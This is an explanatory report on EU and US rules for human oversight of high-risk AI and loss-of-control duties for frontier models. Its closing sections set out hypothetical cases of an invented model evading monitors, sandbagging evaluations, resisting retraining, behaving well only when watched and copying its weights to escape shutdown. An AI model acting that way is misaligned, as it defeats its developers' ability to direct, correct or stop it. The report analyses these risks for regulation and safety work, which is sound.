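# Loss-of-control rules for frontier AI models and human oversight duties for those who use high-risk AI

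## Models, systems and the laws that apply to each

Lawmakers have introduced two kinds of rules to keep people in charge of artificial intelligence (AI). The first requires organisations that use AI for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and lending, to have competent people oversee it. The second requires companies that develop the most capable AI to assess and limit the risk that it escapes human control. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, contains both kinds. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of the second kind. The two kinds of rules apply to different companies and from different dates, and the differences begin with the distinction between a model and a system, which everyday speech treats as the same thing.

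### Model and system

A model is the trained AI itself, a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that they turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To be useful, a model needs an interface and a purpose, and often tools such as a web browser or access to a company's files. The model together with these additions is a system. In its published answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission quotes recital 97, under which models "are essential components of AI systems" but "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

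One model can be part of thousands of systems, so the Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI models. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines such a model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exception matters a good deal when a company uses an unreleased model internally.

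AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) have no category of their own. The Commission takes the preliminary view that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to it.

### Provider and deployer

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service under that name or trademark is also enough. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants with software it bought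 is a deployer, but someone planning a holiday with a chatbot is not.

Under Article 3, a company that builds a system around a model is a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or another company's. A company can be both provider and deployer, since "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. A model on its own has no deployer. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers anywhere in the world who place systems or general-purpose models on the Union market.

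These terms can mislead American readers. In *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which the AGORA archive reproduces, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, which is what a provider does in EU terms. The statute has no term for businesses that only use the AI and places no duties on them. Its definition of "artificial intelligence model" uses the phrase "machine-based system" and is worded much like the EU's definition of an AI system.

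### Two ways of choosing whom to bind

The EU's oversight duties depend on what a system is used for. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or a safety component of one. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Most systems are not high-risk. When the Commission proposed the Act, an estimated 85% of AI systems would have faced no requirements.

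Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a human takes part in the decision, because the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not use it to decide which systems are high-risk. A line in the terms of use also appears insufficient to take a system out of the category if the marketing promotes a high-risk use. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026. An exception covers Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it does not apply to systems that profile people.

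The duties on frontier models depend on capability instead. A developer cannot predict everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, so classifying it by purpose would not work well. Because capability is hard to measure, both the EU and California use a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Under *Article 51*, in the Commission's edition, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Providers may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate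 a model that falls below the threshold.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and the state defines a "frontier model" solely by whether its training exceeds that number, regardless of performance. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage alone would have crossed the threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a training run of the required size. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

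A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is thus presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but falls below California's threshold. Both legislatures knew that this proxy would become outdated. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. According to the California statute's findings, smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

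A model's capability does not determine whether the system using it is high-risk. A CV-ranking tool is high-risk even if it runs on a small, old model, and using the most capable model in the world to draft memos does not make it part of a high-risk system.

### The instruments

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the Act and postpones its high-risk rules. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of general-purpose models can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to the Omnibus's recitals, such codes give no presumption of conformity, though providers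 may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment of its adequacy.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report certain incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's purpose as generating evidence, with companies designing and disclosing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims.

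New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed amendments replacing much of its text in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

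So far, no federal statute overrides these state laws. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive.

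### What applies when

| Rules | Whom they bind | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
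| EU high-risk duties, Annex III uses | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties, Annex I products | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

At the end of 2026, the developer of a frontier model already has legal duties about losing control of it, in Europe and in California, while a European bank that uses the same model for credit scoring has no duty under the AI Act to oversee the result. The specific duty to assign a competent person to oversee the system is still a year away. Other parts of the Act already apply to the bank. Article 5 prohibits some practices, such as emotion recognition in the workplace, and Article 4 requires deployers to take measures supporting their staff's AI literacy, though since the Omnibus it expressly does not guarantee any particular level of literacy. Data protection and employment law also apply throughout.

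The gap exists because the high-risk rules, originally due on 2 August 2026, were delayed. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The Commission first proposed to start the rules once standards were ready, with a final deadline, but the legislators chose fixed dates.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply with them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies by type and model, so if one copy was lawfully sold before the deadline, every later copy of the same design is exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives private vendors an incentive to launch early, although those that keep replacing a product's underlying model may soon lose it.

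### One model in three settings

Suppose that Arden, an invented Californian company with revenues of several billion dollars, trains a general-purpose model called Plover with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in Europe and the United States. Plover is over both thresholds. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that apply to Arden as Plover's provider in the EU. Arden must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Because Plover is presumed to pose systemic risk, Arden must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. In California, Arden is a large frontier developer, so it must publish its framework, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model it releases, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of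 discovering them. Arden keeps all these duties whatever its customers do with Plover.

**The recruitment tool.** A Dutch software firm uses Plover to build a product that ranks job applicants, and puts it on the market in January 2028. A French retailer buys it. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system. The exception for minor tasks does not apply, because ranking applicants in this way involves profiling them. The firm's duties cover risk management, data governance, logging and a design that people can oversee. The retailer is the deployer. Under *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system is involved. Arden still has its duties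 for the model. SB 53 imposes no duties on the Dutch firm or the retailer. If the firm had put the same design on the market before 2 December 2027, neither it nor the retailer would have the high-risk duties until the design changed significantly.

Arden sells an agent of its own, also running on Plover, that reads email, edits documents and books travel. A Polish logistics company gives it to its staff. Arden is now the provider of both the model and the system, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, supervises it in both roles. Arden must ensure that people who deal with the agent know it is an AI. The logistics company meets the definition of a deployer, but general office work is not on the Annex III list. Article 26 therefore does not apply, and nobody at the company has a duty under the Act to oversee the agent, even if it holds the passwords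 to the company's accounts. That will still be true after December 2027. The company must take only the literacy measures.

**The research agent.** Months before Plover's release, Arden's engineers in California connect it to a terminal and a computing cluster and let it run machine-learning experiments, with no customer involved. The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so on that wording alone Plover is not yet one. Machine-learning research is not an Annex III use either. In California, Arden has not "deployed" anything, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. But SB 53 requires Arden's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, expressly including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. Arden must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary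 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Both duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with the same model and $400 million in revenue would still have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not have to produce a framework or send summaries. If Plover had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train, SB 53 would not cover it at all.

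## Human oversight of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Omnibus postponed both duties, until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, but left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

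### The provider's duty to design for oversight

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI system that checks the first cannot satisfy the article on its own, even if it helps the people in charge.

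Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that may emerge when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This applies "in particular" to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight is thus partly a backstop to those requirements, and even diligent human review does not excuse a provider from its work on data quality or accuracy.

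Under paragraph 3, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, when technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a recruitment system could build in a confirmation step before a rejection email goes out, or instruct the deployer to have a second recruiter reread every tenth rejected application. The provider must make these choices before the system reaches the market. It may use "either one or both" types of measure, but paragraph 1 still applies to the system itself, so instructions to the deployer cannot make up for a product that displays only a score.

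Paragraph 4 is more concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
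- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it, a requirement with difficulties of its own that a later section takes up.

Point (b) is unusual because it concerns a weakness in the overseer rather than the product. A provider's warning in the manual is probably not enough to address that weakness, since paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the article doesn't set a test for what is enough.

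All five points describe what a person must be *able* to do. Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each output before it takes effect. A tool that rejects applicants automatically could comply if recruiters can follow what it does and reverse it in time. The employer might still breach the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

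Paragraph 5 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, which searches a database for a person's face or other bodily features, usually from a distance and without the person's active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The paragraph does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer, which could make the check less independent. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26 sets other limits on police searches of recorded footage, including a ban on decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

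### The deployer's duty to appoint overseers

Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, requires a deployer to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use, and its overseers need competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these four terms, but oversight can fail in a different way when each is missing. For example, if a system ranks candidates for a store manager's job, an overseer who has never hired a store manager may lack the competence to judge the ranking, and one who has hired dozens may still need training in what the score means. A junior recruiter who has to justify every departure from the ranking to an impatient manager has little authority, and even a senior recruiter lacks support with 600 applications to clear by Friday evening.

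Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. To the extent that they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank or insurer already subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. A public authority may not use a system if it finds that the system is missing from the EU database in which it should be registered.

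The deployer's strongest duty is to suspend use of the system. If it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Serious incidents trigger further notices. The threshold for suspension is fairly low, since the deployer doesn't need proof of harm. But the deployer must first notice the problem, and its ability to do so depends largely on the provider.

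The instructions for use connect the two articles. The provider chooses the oversight measures under Article 14(3) and passes on those meant for the deployer. The deployer must follow the instructions and use them to monitor the system. It can organise its own staff and resources, but it mostly carries out the provider's plan. If the instructions for a CV-screening tool do not mention that it performs poorly on CVs translated from Arabic, a deployer can follow them fully and still miss the problem.

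### What "effective" means in practice

Spain's AI supervisor produced a non-binding guide intended to help put Article 14 into practice (AESIA, 2025). The guide was part of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out the rules with companies. It distinguishes between human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person validates each action before it takes effect, and human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the system acts and a person can reverse the result afterwards. It recommends validation beforehand for most high-risk uses, even at high volume, because the effects on people's rights may be difficult to undo. This recommendation goes further than the text of Article 14. Under the guide, the deployer chooses the level of autonomy and the provider builds the mechanisms for it.

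AESIA also recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did, so that a company can see how often its overseers disagree with the system. If they have accepted 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the system is extremely reliable or they aren't really checking its output.

The guide describes a "forced error" mode, a function built by the provider that produces deliberate mistakes so the deployer can test and train its staff. In one example, a system that manages insulin treatment proposes an inappropriate dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. In another, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount out of line with a family's income and needs. The agency would confine this mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could become a real one. This precaution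 is sensible, but people may look harder for mistakes in a test session than in ordinary work. The guide also does not specify how many planted errors an overseer may miss and still count as competent.

A European standard may eventually give providers firmer guidance. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. If the final version becomes a harmonised standard under the Act, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the document contains terminology, requirements and guidance, is not specific to any sector and is intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore be less helpful to a retailer that only buys a tool.

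The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, so they do not settle what effective oversight is either. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines on compliance are to follow.

### The recruitment tool under both articles

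The French retailer from the earlier example advertises five store manager jobs and receives 400 applications. The Dutch firm's tool, which runs on Plover, scores each applicant and shortlists the 25 with the highest scores. The retailer appoints two recruiters as overseers. Both have hired store managers before, both have taken the training that the instructions prescribe, and either can depart from the ranking without asking permission.

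What they can achieve depends on both companies:

| What the recruiters must be able to do | What the Dutch firm has to supply | What the retailer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and notice malfunctions | Known weaknesses, accuracy figures, warnings when results look unusual | Staff who read this information and compare it with the results |
| Remain aware of automation bias | An interface that does not hide the CV behind the score | Training and enough time for each decision |
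| Interpret the ranking | An explanation of what the score measures and what affected it | Knowledge of the job |
| Disregard or reverse the ranking | Access to all 400 applications and a way to move any of them | Real permission to do so |

An arrangement that looks reasonable can still fail on the last row. If the recruiters open only the 25 applications that the tool recommends, they will probably notice a weak candidate at interview, but they will miss a strong one that the tool ranked 310th. The firm should therefore give the retailer access to the whole list and tell it, in the instructions, to sample the lower ranks.

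The Dutch firm would probably breach Article 14 if the tool deleted low-scoring applications before anyone could see them, or if it gave recruiters no means of interpreting the score. The retailer would breach Article 26 if it appointed an assistant with orders to accept the ranking, ignored an instruction to sample rejected applications, or kept using the tool after discovering that it marks down people who took time off to raise children. If a trained recruiter with enough time reads a good application and misjudges it, that alone is unlikely to breach either article, because the duties concern the conditions for oversight and set no rate at which people must catch errors. These are interpretations of the text, since neither article applies to such a tool yet.

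Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) points out that a retailer that builds its own agent to sift CVs can become a provider. The retailer must then meet the design duties as well.

Article 99 of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and deployers that breach their duties. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could thus be fined up to €60 million, even if its recruiters had never wrongly rejected an applicant.

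### Whether overseers catch errors

The articles assume that a suitable person with a good interface will notice when the system is wrong. Experiments give reasons to doubt it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested a setup similar to the recruitment tool. They asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. The researchers signalled candidates' race through names and affinity group memberships, and controlled for the quality of the résumés. Without AI recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, participants selected candidates of all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to select candidates who did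 not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

This was an experiment with simulated hiring, and the participants had none of the preparation that Article 26 demands. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested trained professionals. In that study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

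Competence matters, since the experienced radiologists withstood bad advice more than twice as often as the beginners. It was not enough, though, because even they made mistakes in more than half of the cases where the system was wrong. A real product should be wrong less often than the one in this experiment, but that may not make the overseer's job easier, because people who have seen 200 good recommendations have more reason to trust the next one than people who have seen 10.

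Human oversight can serve purposes other than catching errors. AESIA argues that organisations must keep a human component when they hand control to an AI system, partly so that responsibility and accountability remain manageable. This argument has some merit, because an applicant who suspects discrimination needs someone to question. Article 86 of the Act gives people significantly affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. A company that has appointed an overseer and recorded the decision will also find it harder to blame the software.

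But overseers can be held accountable for decisions they don't control. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. A recruiter who signs off 400 rankings in an afternoon would be a good example of such an overseer. The accountability argument is strongest where overseers have the time, information and authority to change the outcome, which are also the conditions under which they are most likely to catch mistakes. The evidence therefore favours a demanding reading of Article 14, in which a provider or deployer has to measure whether its overseers notice errors, and gives little support to relying on a human signature as a safeguard.

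### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It regulates some businesses that merely use AI, on which the state's SB 53 puts no duties. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the act applies from 1 July 2027 and covers employers that use an "automated decision system" to discipline or dismiss employees. The term includes any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement and materially affects people. The definition does not depend on computing power, so an old attendance-scoring program may fall under the law.

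An employer may not rely solely on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. If the reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can no longer use the flag to support a dismissal.

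Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the overseer must be able to override the output, but the output may stand if the overseer does nothing. In California, when an employer relies primarily on an output, a human reviewer must support it before the employer can act on it. This makes it harder, though not impossible, for automation bias to lead to passive acceptance. The reviewer may still corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, such as timecards, and so repeat any mistakes in that data.

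Employees also receive written notice that the employer primarily relied on such a system and that a human corroborated the result. They can request a description of their data that the system used. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The law does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that this will lead to litigation. The penalty is $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law and seek further remedies in court, including punitive damages, but the law gives employees no standalone right to sue.

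SB 947 also does not cover hiring. A bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered it, along with virtually all other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A Californian shop that uses the Dutch firm's tool to rank applicants therefore has no duty under SB 947 to check the ranking, although the state's discrimination and privacy rules may apply. The law also has no counterpart to Article 14. A Californian employer can corroborate a dismissal from its own files, but if the software vendor will not disclose which data the system used, the employer may be unable to give the employee the description the law requires.

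### Model tendencies and unlisted uses

Articles 14 and 26 cover a system doing a particular job. Their closest provision on the underlying model's behaviour is the requirement that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Neither article requires anyone to test whether the model tends to mislead the people who check it or behaves differently when observed. If Plover had such a tendency, the two recruiters would struggle to detect it, because the ranking they see and any explanation of it would come from the same model.

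Both articles also apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover the Polish logistics company's office agent from the earlier example.

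## Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act deals with a model's own tendencies through a separate set of duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Act states these duties in only a few lines, and the Code of Practice turns them into a procedure. Signatories with such a model must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control.

### What the Act requires

Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk meets three conditions. It must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

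Many everyday failures fall outside this definition. If an office agent keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop, the user has briefly lost control of it, but the failure is a fault in one product. It starts to look like a systemic risk if the agent could ignore the instruction only because its model is unusually capable, and if thousands of other agents run on the same model.

The definition doesn't mention control, but Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, does. The risks it lists from international work on AI include unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent, meaning models that pursue something other than what people intended. It also refers to models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty of its own.

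Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires them to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether the risks stem from the model's development, release or use. Point (c) concerns serious incidents, which have their own section. Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. None of these points mentions loss of control by name or indicates what level of risk is unacceptable.

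### The Code's definition

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) fills part of this gap. Its Safety and Security chapter defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation. The chapter describes those three as risks from "enabling" something, usually for a malicious person, whereas loss of control can occur without one.

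The word "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. If Plover, the invented model from the earlier examples, keeps running experiments that its engineers have told it to drop, they can no longer direct it. If they retrain it to stop and it behaves better only while they watch, they have failed to modify it. If it has copied itself to a server they don't know about, they can no longer shut it down, even though the original still responds to every command.

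The word "reliably" makes the definition stricter, since a shutdown command that works in 99 trials out of 100 might not satisfy it, but the Code sets no success rate. The Code also doesn't specify which humans must have control. When a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer switch off every copy, but each person who runs a copy can still switch off that one. If the weights are stolen, a human can still direct the model, but that human is the thief. The phrase "humans losing the ability" fits both cases badly, and the Code deals with theft mainly through its security rules.

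The definition also lists possible sources of loss of control. A model may pursue something other than what people intend or value, reason about itself, copy or improve itself, deceive people, resist changes to its goals, seek power, or build and improve AI on its own. None of these requires a model to have wishes in the human sense. For example, the glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms in it. An evaluator can look for that pattern without deciding whether the model wants to deceive anyone.

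### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 sorts the sources of systemic risk into model capabilities, model propensities, and a group of affordances and other factors. A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings allow it to do.

| Kind of source | Example from the Code | What it could mean for Plover | How Arden could respond |
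|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Evading human oversight | Plover can hide a forbidden step from the program that monitors it | Build a stronger monitor; restrict who can use the model |
| Propensity | Harmful resistance to goal modification | Plover tends to work against attempts to retrain it | Change the training data or the training itself |
| Affordance | Access to tools and computational power | Plover has a terminal and a password for the computing cluster | Take the password away |

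Loss of control usually requires a combination of capabilities, tendencies and affordances, such as internet access. A model that can evade its monitor but has no tendency to do so is less dangerous than one with both the ability and the tendency, and neither can copy itself to another computer without a network connection. Affordances are the easiest of the three to change. A developer can cut off internet access in an afternoon but may need months to find out why a model resists correction. However, a customer may later connect the model to the internet.

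Capabilities are generally easier to test than propensities. If a model escapes from a test environment once, it has shown that it can. A thousand tests without an escape attempt are weaker evidence about its tendencies, since the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The Code also lists the ability to recognise tests, as part of self-reasoning.

The list of affordances includes the "level of human oversight". Article 14 makes oversight a requirement for high-risk systems, while the Code treats it as one of the conditions that make a model more or less risky. Under the Code, a provider has to consider how much oversight customers are likely to exercise.

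### The procedure, from framework to Model Report

Suppose Arden signs the Code before it releases Plover. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risks (Measure 1.1). Arden must finalise the framework at least two weeks before Plover reaches the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4). During development, Arden runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute (Measure 1.2). At a minimum, it must carry out the full assessment before release.

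Arden begins by identifying Plover's systemic risks. For most risks, the company works out whether they apply, but Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to include the four specified risks. Arden must therefore include loss of control even if Plover has always behaved well. Under Measure 2.2, Arden writes scenarios for each risk. One scenario might describe an agent running on Plover that finds a message saying a newer model will replace it, and then copies Plover's weights to a rented server.

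Arden must next define tiers, the levels of risk against which it will judge the model. For a specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers that are defined in terms of capabilities and include at least one the model has not yet reached. Arden may also include propensities or risk estimates. Suppose it builds 100 tasks in which Plover must get a forbidden action past a monitor. It puts a success rate below 5% in tier 1, a rate from 5% to 30% in tier 2 and anything higher in tier 3. The framework must outline which safeguards each tier calls for and estimate when Arden will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

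Arden then analyses the risk. It gathers general information, such as research papers and past incidents (Measure 3.1), and evaluates Plover with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour (Measure 3.2). Appendix 3 adds details that are important for loss of control. Evaluators must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). They must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the appendix, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

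Independent external evaluators must normally take part as well. Arden may do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also do without them if Plover is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model (Appendix 2). A model that has not gone through the full procedure can still serve as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, Arden knows it well enough, and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The exception for similarly safe models is unlikely to help a company at the frontier for long, because the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

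Arden uses the test results to model how each scenario could unfold (Measure 3.3) and to estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). Although the tiers must be measurable, the estimate may be either a number or a word such as "moderate".

Suppose Plover gets past the monitor in 24 of the 100 tasks, which puts it in tier 2. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and improvements made after testing, so if Arden believes better prompting could raise the score by ten points, it should apply the tier 3 safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, Arden may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as holding back or restricting the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

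Measure 5.1's examples of safeguards include filtering out training data that might teach a model to write misleading accounts of its own reasoning, monitoring inputs and outputs, opening access to the model in stages, and developing defences against a model's ability to subvert the other safeguards. Commitment 6 covers security, and its definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Arden must reduce the risk that Plover copies out its own weights, for example by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment (Appendix 4.4). A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

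Finally, Arden writes a Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and describes how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Arden does not have to wait for approval at any step, but it must give the AI Office access to the report by the time Plover goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

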